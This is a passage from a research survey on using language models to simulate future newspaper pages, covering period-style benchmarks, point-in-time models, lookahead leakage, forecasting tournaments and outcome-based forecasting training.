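A prompt can change a model's answers, but the later events remain in its weights, so lookahead leakage can still affect forecasts even when the prompt has a high success rate.

### Writing as if from a past year

*Chronologic* uses real text from the past to test how well models write as if it were an earlier year. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930, including letters, newspapers, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous works, which models might have memorized.

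Each question describes a context. For example, one asks how Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, would have described the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India in 1922. In his real answer, Basu credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. In a wrong answer, a British commission in 1882 credits Macaulay. A model therefore has to match a particular point of view as well as a year.

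The researchers measure date fidelity by comparing their dating program's estimates for a model's answers with its estimates for real passages of the same date and length. A score near 100 means that the program's estimates barely distinguish the two groups. The human authenticity score comes from another program that detects signs of language-model writing, and a high score means that it detected few. For the generation score, a Claude model compares each answer with real and wrong answers. Real answers average 90 on this scale.

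| Model | Date fidelity | Average date error | Generation | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 79.1 years too late | 26.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 27.5 years too late | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with further training | 98.9 | 2.9 years too late | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 6.6 years too late | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 years too late | 71.4 | 23.7 |

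GPT-4o wrote text that sounded almost eighty years too modern. GPT-6 Astra's wording matched the requested period almost perfectly, so a current model can write in the style of another time when prompted to. The content of its writing was still well below that of real text, and the authenticity program usually classified its text as machine-written.

In their remaining errors, the models tend to exaggerate whatever most distinguishes the past from today. They add "thees" and "thous" to dialogue where nobody would have used them and make female characters too pious. Present-day writers who imagine 2036 have the same tendency. A measure of date fidelity may even give higher scores to exaggerated passages, since they are easy to date.

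The context influences what the models write. GPT-5.4's generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers attached the wrong contexts to the questions. The reasoning models also picked the real answer 71 to 84 percent of the time when the alternative was a poor answer they had written. Sampling several pages and having the model select the best might therefore improve a simulation, but it would also change the probabilities that make a set of pages useful as a forecast.

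*Chronologic* tested those probabilities separately in open models by checking whether the real answer was more probable than the wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the real answer the highest probability in only 10.8 percent of the fill-in questions and 8.8 percent of the generation questions. Models trained mainly on modern text can do worse than chance on this test because they give higher probability to wrong answers in a modern style. The researchers therefore distinguish between producing one suitable answer and representing how likely different answers were at the time. Forecasting from many sampled pages requires the second ability.

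### From a past year to a future one

GPT-6 Astra's success with past years rules out the simplest explanation for unrealistic futures, which is that a model can only write from its own present. The verb tense results for OLMo2-1B don't contradict this, because that model is far smaller, received one line about the year instead of a description of a document, and had no chance to reason first.

However, a model told that it is 1884 can draw on training text from 1884. A high score on past years shows that the model can select the right part of its training text, which is a different skill from extrapolating to a year that has no text yet.

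The two tasks also require opposite uses of knowledge. A model writing from 2018 has to leave out the pandemic, although its training data covers it. When the same model writes from 2036, it has to allow for events of that size without any data on which ones will occur. A model that perfectly suppressed everything after 2018 would do the first task well but might still write a 2036 in which nothing unexpected had happened.

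Style is a weaker test for the near future as well. A model that ignored the date 2036 would write the English of 2026, which may be only slightly different, whereas the English of a model that ignored the date 1884 would be obviously wrong, by more than a century. The best current model for dating text by its wording has an average error of four years, so it could have trouble detecting a ten-year shift in a single page. The events, prices and names on the page would be more informative than its style.

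A past year can still stand in for the future if the model was trained only on text from before that year. Prompting can't create this condition in a model that was also trained on later text.

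## Models that have read nothing after a chosen year

A point-in-time model is trained only on text available up to a chosen date. If that date is the end of 2013, researchers could give the model a newspaper header from December 2023, ten years after its training text ends. They could have it write thousands of pages for that day and compare them with the page the newspaper printed. They would not have to wait until 2036 to check a ten-year simulation, or rely on a modern model not to use what it learned from later text.

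Owain Evans proposes this kind of test in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, with a model whose training text ends in 2019 forecasting events up to 2024. He is especially interested in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the model could not foresee the outbreak, it might have used the first reports to predict the following months, which human forecasters often got wrong.

### Knowledge that arrives too early

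Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa gave a language model earnings calls from 2019 and had it predict the risks the companies would face in 2020. *DatedGPT*, a conference poster by Yan and Tang, reports that 6.8 percent of the outputs contained "COVID-19", a term that did not exist in 2019. This is lookahead leakage, in which a model appears to predict events that its training text already described.

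The same experiment produced less obvious leaks. The words "pandemic" and "supply chain" appeared significantly more often in predictions for 2020 than in predictions for 2019. A researcher can throw out every forecast that mentions COVID-19, but "supply chain" is an ordinary business phrase, so no single forecast that contains it looks suspicious. Similarly, if a simulated front page for December 2020 reported empty shelves and a boom in home offices, the model could be drawing on leaked knowledge of that year.

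How much leakage matters depends on the task. Finance researchers often measure it by having models read company news and predict the next day's share prices. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that portfolios based on their point-in-time models did about as well as those based on the much larger Llama 3.1, and concluded that leakage was modest.

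*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models within one family. Each model rated headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When models rated headlines from the year after their cutoff, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. For the family's 2024 model, which had trained on pages from all those years, the difference was 0.33 points.

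They also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 0.26 points, from a regression that measures what the 2024 model's rating adds to the earlier model's rating. But a second model could add something even without leakage, because two imperfect ratings of a headline are usually better than one. The difference between 0.28 and 0.33 is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of leakage, although part of it may come from the 2024 model being slightly better in general.

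Leaked knowledge can add only a little in this task because the headline in the prompt already contains the news. But a model writing a page dated ten years ahead has to invent the news, and leaked knowledge could supply nearly all of it.

### Starting again from old text

Training a recent model further on text from 2013 doesn't turn it into a model of 2013, though it takes less compute than training a new one. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Time Machine GPT*. They trained a series of small models called TiMaGPT from scratch, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, on news articles and Wikipedia pages as they stood on December 31 of that year. For comparison, they also trained the 2022 model further on the text of each earlier year.

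The further-trained models had a much lower perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" in the years before the pandemic than the models trained from scratch. They also had a lower perplexity on the names of future heads of government and state, even two years before those leaders took office. The test covered 310 leaders in 154 countries who took power between 2013 and 2020. Some familiarity is reasonable, since most leaders are in the news before they win, but the models trained from scratch show how much a model could learn from the text of the time.

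The TiMaGPT models were useful for exposing leakage but could not have simulated a newspaper. Each had 117 million parameters and scored about 25 percent on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, which is about the same as random guessing.

Later models are much larger. He et al. first trained ChronoGPT, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 7 billion tokens from before 2000. They then trained it on another 65 billion tokens in date order, up to 2024, and saved a model for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* notes that the assistant version with a 1999 cutoff leaves over two decades of later events for testing.

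Yan and colleagues separately trained twelve DatedGPT models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, which took roughly 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. The researchers selected pages by collection date, so the training text can include older pages but not later ones.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) extends the method to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The resulting models come close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B on tests of common sense and language comprehension, so a strict cutoff seems to weaken a model of this size only a little. They are still far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

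Turning such a model into an assistant can also leak later information, because present-day people or models usually write the training examples. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers about web pages from each year. A script then rejected any pair containing a word that was neither on the page nor on a short list of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, which left about 60,000 pairs per year. The modern model still chose what to ask about, so the pairs may pass on some present-day interests.

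Old books and newspapers allow much earlier cutoffs, and therefore much longer horizons. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on books and records from 1700 to 1913. It also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) applies the same approach to classical Chinese.

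| Model | Parameters | Main training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | 117 million | News and Wikipedia | Each year, 2011–2022 |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | Web pages, news and science | Each year, 1999–2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Web pages | Each year, 2013–2024 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | Chinese books | 1840 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English books | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Historical text | Several, 1913–1946 |
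| talkie | 13 billion | English books, newspapers, journals and patents | 1930 |

### Whether the cutoff holds

The simplest check is to look for a word that nobody could have known before the cutoff. Yan and Tang give each DatedGPT model the start of a sentence about a top concern for the US economy in 2020 and measure the probability that it continues with "Covid". A model trained only on text from before 2020 should give this word almost no probability and give a higher probability to a word like "tariffs". Any substantial probability for "Covid" would mean that the training data included later text.

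Their other example is harder to interpret. It measures the probability that a model continues "The winner of the 2020 U.S. presidential election is President-elect" with "Joe Biden". Biden was already running in 2019, so a good forecaster at the end of that year would have given him a considerable chance, and a low probability would not be a good sign. The prompt also contains a hint that the incumbent didn't win, because newspapers don't normally call a re-elected president "president-elect". A high probability could therefore come from leakage, sensible forecasting or the wording.

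Researchers also look for a rise in perplexity after the cutoff. Yan and colleagues tested their 2020 model on company headlines from 2013 to 2024. Its perplexity, relative to its average, turned upward around 2020 and kept rising. The models with other cutoffs showed the same pattern.

A rise like this does not identify an exact date, as an experiment by Liu shows. Liu trained two models with 294 million parameters on the same Chinese books from before 1840, but also trained one of them on 34 million characters of later court records and other books. Both were tested on an official history of the Qing dynasty, written between 1914 and 1927, which describes events year by year. The models' measured surprise differed by no more than 2 percent for the decades up to the 1810s. The model without the later records had 7 percent higher surprise for events of the 1820s, before the 1840 cutoff, and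 10 to 20 percent higher surprise for events from the 1840s on.

The difference began about twenty years before the nominal cutoff because officials did not compile the court chronicle for 1821 to 1850 until 1856, so the books from before 1840 did not include it. The test therefore measured how well the training text covered each decade. Coverage matters for any point-in-time model because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. A model with a cutoff of December 2013 was trained on far less text about 2013 than a model from 2024.

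A rise in perplexity also doesn't prove that the training text is free of later writing. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the *Collected Works of Liang Qichao*, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of Qing reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the most probable continuation was the name of the next reign, which began in 1851.

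After a thorough clean-up, that continuation fell from first place to 203rd. A search of the books still found later material, including a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the model would have detected these notes.

English archives have similar problems. TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to library records that date a journal by the year of its first volume, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated before 1913.

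To see how common such leaks were, the researchers asked several historical models about 1,744 events and counted an answer as correct only if it included the year. One version of TypewriterLM was right about 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of those after it. The low score on later events is weak evidence that leaks are rare, because a model that can't recall most of the events it was supposed to read about would probably fail to recall most leaked events too.

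On the same test, talkie's chat version scored 34.5 percent before its cutoff and 0.0 percent after it. Yet Levine and colleagues report that talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though a program filtered the training text for anachronisms. An earlier, smaller version could name laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s.

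Even correctly dated training text would contain a faint trace of the future. Evans observes that which old texts survive depends on what later generations cared about. Libraries have taken better care of Einstein's early papers than of a forgotten rival's, so the successful theory would appear more often in a model's training text, drawn from what survives from 1910, than in what a reader saw in 1910.

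### A model of 1930 on the year 2026

talkie is well suited to one part of the task. Its base model did best in every category when *Chronologic* compared the probabilities that models gave to real and wrong answers. Its chat version scored only 32.9 for the content of its own writing, however, compared with 66.6 for Kimi K3, a modern model. The model that best represents what people of the time were likely to write is much worse at writing it.

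With 13 billion parameters, talkie does only about as well on HellaSwag as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion. This is partly because HellaSwag uses modern web text and partly because of the quality of the scans. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. In April 2026 they were training a larger model and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

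People have also asked talkie directly about its future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's description of 2026, in which Europe has a billion inhabitants, iron railroads cross the continent, steamships connect London and New York in ten days, and people spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London.

The ten-day crossing is the most revealing detail, because by 1930, talkie's cutoff, the fastest liners needed only about five days. Even a poor forecaster extending the trends of 1930 would have made the ships faster or replaced them with aircraft. The answer reads like nineteenth-century writing about future progress, which is plentiful in talkie's training text. This is close to a counterfactual present, except that the "present" seems to be several decades before the cutoff. The training text covers a long period, and a plain question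 about 2026 doesn't specify 1930 as the starting point.

When asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie gave a more sensible answer. It predicted that there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it included a warning about "smouldering animosities" and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria the following year, and Italy joined the attack on Yugoslavia in 1941. Many newspapers of the 1920s discussed both rivalries, so the answer reflects the worries of the time well.

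Neither answer is much evidence of calibration. Each is a single sample, and a model that gave war a 40 percent chance would answer "no" more often than "yes". The second question is also a poor test because a confident "yes" could have come from the leaked details about the war. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to judge talkie's answers during training and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave the chat version some modern habits. The base model would be a better subject. Researchers could have it write a thousand newspaper pages from a 1940 header and count how many mention a war in Europe.

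In Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy*, historians object that talkie was announced with claims of predictive ability but without the evidence others would need to reproduce the experiment. The criticism of the claims is too harsh, since Levine and colleagues call their measurement an early attempt and plan better ones. The demand for reproducible evidence is fair, and Luo and colleagues have since released a similar set of events along with their model.

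### How prediction gets worse with distance

Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period. Liu credits them with pointing out that researchers should compare such a decline with a control model, because text from some years may simply be harder to predict.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* builds this comparison into its measure. Rahul Thomas, Adam Block and Micah Goldblum took three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. If L(s,t) is the loss on pages from year t of a model trained on pages from year s, the excess loss is

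ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The last term is the loss of a model trained on other pages from the test year. Subtracting it removes the effect of a year whose pages are easy or hard for any model to predict. In an invented example, the 2013 model has a loss of 3.10 on pages from 2023, and the 2023 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same pages. The excess loss is 0.10, which means that the older model's perplexity is about 10.5 percent higher.

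In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart, faster towards later years than towards earlier ones. The models did not suddenly fail at any gap up to the longest, twelve years, which is slightly more than the horizon for a front page of December 2036.

Some of this decline reflects changes in which pages were collected rather than events in the world. The sharpest changes in all three collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of different websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A model trained on pages from 2016 therefore lost accuracy partly because it could not predict that the crawler would cover more websites. On the camera account of Hubinger and colleagues, predicting such changes is part of predicting future training text, but it doesn't help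 anyone who wants to know about future events. The spread of AI-written pages after 2022 may have had a similar effect.

Other features of the experiment probably make the decline look too small. The experiment dates each page by the year the crawler collected it, so the 2023 pages include some written before 2013, which are not in the older model's future.

The single-year models also had no chance to learn a trend. In a related experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained some models on every year up to a cutoff and others on only the last five years, then tested both on the next year. The models with less history usually did better on general web pages and medical abstracts, while neither method had a clear advantage on scientific preprints. Older text did not automatically teach the models how the next year would differ. But the training text had no date labels, so the models could not easily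 tell which text was old, and the experiment does not show whether labelled history would help.

Average loss is also a rough measure of foresight, and short descriptions of events make a more direct test. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 of them from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured surprise in bits per byte,

−log₂ P(description) / number of bytes

where a byte is roughly one letter. Surprise increased after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar increase for TypewriterLM and two other historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia. A modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such increase, so the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict.

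Still, only a small part of this surprise can come from the events themselves. Suppose one model gives an election result a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/1,000. In a 100-byte description of the result, the second model's far worse forecast adds only about 9 bits of surprise, or 0.09 bits per byte. An unfamiliar name or a word such as "transistor" could easily add as much. Surprise probably levelled off after the 1960s because talkie had almost no useful information about events either 40 or 70 years ahead, and its surprise came from language and subjects that were equally unfamiliar to it. The levelling off can't mean that events 70 years ahead are as predictable as events 40 years ahead.

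Questions about events avoid some of these problems. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) generates true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from each day's news. The tested models' accuracy fell significantly between January 2020 and December 2024, whether or not they had access to a limited archive of news articles.

A similar test could work for point-in-time models without requiring them to answer questions. It would pair each description of something that happened with an alternative that was equally plausible beforehand and used nearly the same words, such as "the governing party won" and "the governing party lost". Unfamiliar names would then lower the probability of both versions by the same amount, and the difference in probability would show which outcome the model rated more likely.

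## Predictions checked against later events

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for events before they happen, and the organizers score the answers afterwards. No training text contains the outcomes, so lookahead leakage is not a problem. The AI entrants, usually called bots, use language models to read the news and produce a probability. For events up to a few months away, the best bots now do about as well as expert human forecasters. Forecasting these events is much easier than writing a front page ten years ahead, but the tournaments are the best available evidence of what language models can predict.

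### Professionals and bots at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared bots with a team of professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The head-to-head score then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what really happened:

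score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80 percent chance and the bots give it 70 percent. The bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it doesn't, because they gave the second outcome 30 percent and the professionals gave it only 20. A more cautious team can therefore do worse on most questions and still finish nearly even. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead on average.

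| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between giving the actual outcome 70.2 percent and giving it 70 percent. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935), so the result is a statistical tie. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so the teams may not be equally good. But a year earlier the professionals led by 20 points, which corresponds to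 giving actual outcomes about 22 percent more probability than the bots did.

The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. An AI system won this seasonal contest for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup uses peer scores, which compare the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average for the other participants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, before the contest ended, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters,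 but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

Points in the Cup add up over questions, so it helps to answer many of them, which is easy for a bot. A bot's rank can therefore overstate its forecasting skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 forecasters in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who took part most fully.

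### The information that bots receive

Metaculus prompts its own bots with the question, some background, a summary of recent news and the line "Today is", followed by the date. The model then writes down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and a short scenario for each answer before it gives a probability.

This prompt gives the true date, and the news summary covers the months since the model's cutoff. The model therefore doesn't have to work out what has happened in the meantime, which is the main difficulty with a page dated 2036. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is good for a question that closes in six weeks but much worse for a page dated ten years ahead, because many small monthly chances of change add up over that time.

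Some forecasters receive market prices too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but figures in Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) support part of the objection. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 442 did worse on questions taken from prediction markets than the market prices they had been given, and none demonstrably beat those prices.

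A program that copied the price would therefore have done better than most of the forecasters. The superforecasters' median did not demonstrably beat the price either, so we can learn little from these questions about the skill of people or machines. A model writing a page for December 2036 would have no prices to copy for most of its stories.

### Later events as the answer key

Tournaments measure forecasting skill by checking predictions against later events, and the same check can be used to train models to forecast. Developers take old news, hide everything after a certain date, have a model predict what happened next, and reward it according to the outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version of this method in *Future-as-Label*. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells training data made this way. One of the company's sample questions asks whether,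 as of June 1, 2025, any corporate acquisition will exceed the record of $180.95 billion.

Turtel and colleagues fix a date t and generate a yes-or-no question from articles published by then. The model being trained, called the predictor, receives the question and articles from no later than t. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability p. A second model, the resolver, searches later sources to establish whether the event happened, without access to the prediction. The predictor's reward is

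ln p if the event happened, and ln(1 − p) if it did not

The predictor makes four attempts at each question. If they give probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and the event happens, the rewards are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, which average −0.30. Training then makes the reasoning in the last two attempts more probable and the reasoning in the first two less probable. On a single question, the most confident correct attempt always gets the highest reward, but confident attempts that turn out wrong lose far more than correct ones gain. Over thousands of questions about events that happen 70 percent of the time, the best average reward comes from saying 70 percent.

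The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 questions generated the same way and 293 written by people at Metaculus, all with prediction dates from February 2025 on. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. Lower is better for both.

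| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated questions: Brier score | Generated questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, seven forecasts combined | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training improved the Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27 percent and put the model ahead of one seven times its size. But the untrained model was barely better than answering "50 percent" to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. By the logarithmic score used in training, it was slightly worse than that baseline. Much of the improvement may have come from learning the useful skill of not being overconfident, rather than from learning what will happen.

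Qwen3's training text could also have included some of the test events from February and March 2025. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events came after the model's cutoff, but Alibaba has not published a cutoff and did not release the model until April 2025. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it had memorized few of these test events.

### Fifty thousand questions from the news

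A model has a good chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly for the wrong reasons. To simulate a front page, it must also supply names, and there are many possible names. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on questions with short written answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko).

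They made the questions in several steps:

1. One language model read about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and wrote up to three questions about each, with background, a deadline and an answer taken from the article.
2. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, then chose the best remaining question for each article.
3. The second model rewrote passages that gave away the answer. More than 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though the instructions forbade it.
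4. The researchers removed questions with numerical answers and those about events before 2024.

This left about 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions. Step 3 was essential because training on questions that still contained hints made the model worse at forecasting.

For each question, a search program found up to five relevant passages in a fixed collection of a million news articles, using only articles published at least a month before the answer became known. Chandak and colleagues avoided ordinary search engines because publishers update old articles and later events can affect the order of the results. Adding the passages improved the tested models' accuracy by 9 to 18 percent, and using more than five gave no further benefit.

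The model gives an answer and the probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

The first 1 rewards a correct answer, and the remaining terms are a version of the Brier score. With the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40 percent of the questions, because an unlikely guess earned hardly more. If the model's best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right and it reports 10 percent, its average reward is only 0.01, compared with zero for "Unknown" at zero confidence. The extra 1 raises that average to 0.11, and the average is still highest when q equals the true probability. With this full reward, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. Rewarding correct answers alone produced badly calibrated models.

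Chandak and colleagues tested the final model, the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster8B, on 302 questions about May to August 2025, using newspapers that had not supplied any training questions. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. It also gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, though fewer than some other large models. Its calibration improved on ordinary science and general-knowledge tests too, so training had a general effect on how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Some of the gain on news questions may simply come from newer information, because the 52,000 training outcomes covered events in 2024 and early 2025 that help with questions about the following summer.

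Both experiments use timestamps to determine which articles the model may see and which events can serve as answers. A date label in a prompt is instead meant to change what the model writes, and neither experiment tests whether the label "2036" would do so. Chandak and colleagues tried ordering the training questions by resolution date and found no notable difference from a shuffled order. The forecast horizons were also short, ranging from days to several weeks in the training questions of Turtel and colleagues.

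### When more news makes a forecast worse

Dated news does not always help. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mainly study false articles planted to mislead a forecaster, and they found that such articles easily misled small models. They also ran the same models on genuine news alone, and those results are more relevant here.

One test used 500 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. Without any news, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a Brier score of 0.159. With relevant articles, its score worsened to 0.250, the same as answering "50 percent" every time. A second model, Hermes, also worsened, from 0.192 to 0.226.

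With the articles, both models became slightly better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. But the Qwen model's average probability rose from 33 to 49 percent, although only 15 percent of the events happened. Newspapers report that a merger is under discussion or that a minister may resign, but seldom report that nothing is going on. A model that treats every related article as evidence for "yes" will therefore assign probabilities that are too high. In one case, coverage of a reported letter of apology from Ukraine's president to Donald Trump led the model to a badly wrong forecast.

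The Qwen model's score improved to 0.184 when Lu and Zhang told it to consider how often such events usually happen and to discount speculation, and gave it fewer articles. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median gave 0.222. Market prices scored 0.074, better than any of these systems. Giving every event a 15 percent chance would also have scored better, at 0.127, though that comparison is somewhat unfair because the 15 percent figure is known only in hindsight.

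These results are consistent with the benefit that Chandak and colleagues found from adding news. In their questions, an event had usually happened and the model had to name the person or place, so an article that listed the candidates helped a great deal. The answer to most of Lu and Zhang's questions was "no". A model writing a simulated newspaper faces both problems, because it must choose which events happen and who takes part. Because a newspaper is meant to be full of events, the model could easily make 2036 too dramatic.

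Lu and Zhang dated articles by when they were crawled, because the publication dates declared on the pages were unreliable. They collected 17.4 million articles crawled between June 2024 and September 2025, but the declared dates ran from 1995 to 2029. The crawl date gives the latest possible date of writing, and they allowed only articles collected in the 60 days before each forecast. The declared dates would also be dangerous as date labels for training, because a false "2029" makes future labels less believable.

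### Three events on one page

Each tournament question covers one event, while a front page reports many events that have to fit together. A model can predict each event well on its own and still write pages whose events could not all happen together.

Suppose a country will hold an early election in October 2036 if, and only if, its government loses a confidence vote in September. It can get a new prime minister that year only through this election. The government has a 40 percent chance of losing the vote, and the prime minister would then have an even chance of losing the election. The probability of an election is therefore also 40 percent, and the probability of a new prime minister is 20 percent.

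Now suppose that a model knows all three numbers but decides each story by a separate random draw.

| What the page reports | Correct probability | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Vote won, no election, same prime minister | 60% | 28.8% |
| Vote lost, election held, same prime minister | 20% | 12.8% |
| Vote lost, election held, new prime minister | 20% | 3.2% |
| Any other combination | 0% | 55.2% |

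More than half of this model's pages describe combinations of events that could not happen. On 7.2 percent of them, a new prime minister takes office even though the government survives and there is no election. But across many pages, each event occurs exactly as often as it should, so a calibration test that checked each event separately would not detect the problem.

Language models don't normally write in separate draws, because each token depends on the text before it. For three events A, B and C, the probability of the whole combination is

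P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

After writing about the lost vote, a model can raise the probability of an election to 100 percent. To produce realistic pages, it needs good conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of one event given that another has happened.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test, whose results will be more informative about simulated newspapers than another tie on single questions would be.

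Alexander separates conditional questions from causal ones. For example, the Democrats might win an election because the economy is already bad. A bad economy would then be more likely after their victory, even if they did nothing to harm it. A model simulating a page needs only the conditional probability, since the page should report the victory and the bad economy together regardless of which caused the other. The causal question matters to someone using the page to decide how to vote.

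### Testing a whole page

Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their study because it is unclear how to grade them. At least three grading methods are possible, and researchers have tried parts of each.

The easiest check is for logical consistency, which doesn't require waiting for the events. If a model gives a party a 60 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of not winning, a trader who sold a $1 bet on each outcome at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out $1. The larger this guaranteed profit, the more inconsistent the predictions. Chandak and colleagues ran such checks on yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. Their training improved the model's consistency by 44 percent on a measure based on trading profits and by 19 percent on a statistical one.

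But the model that makes separate draws would pass these checks. Its probabilities add up correctly and offer no guaranteed profit to a trader who knows only the rules of probability. Its mistake is about the country's constitution, so a consistency test can catch it only if someone includes the rule that a new prime minister requires an election. A newspaper depends on thousands of such rules.

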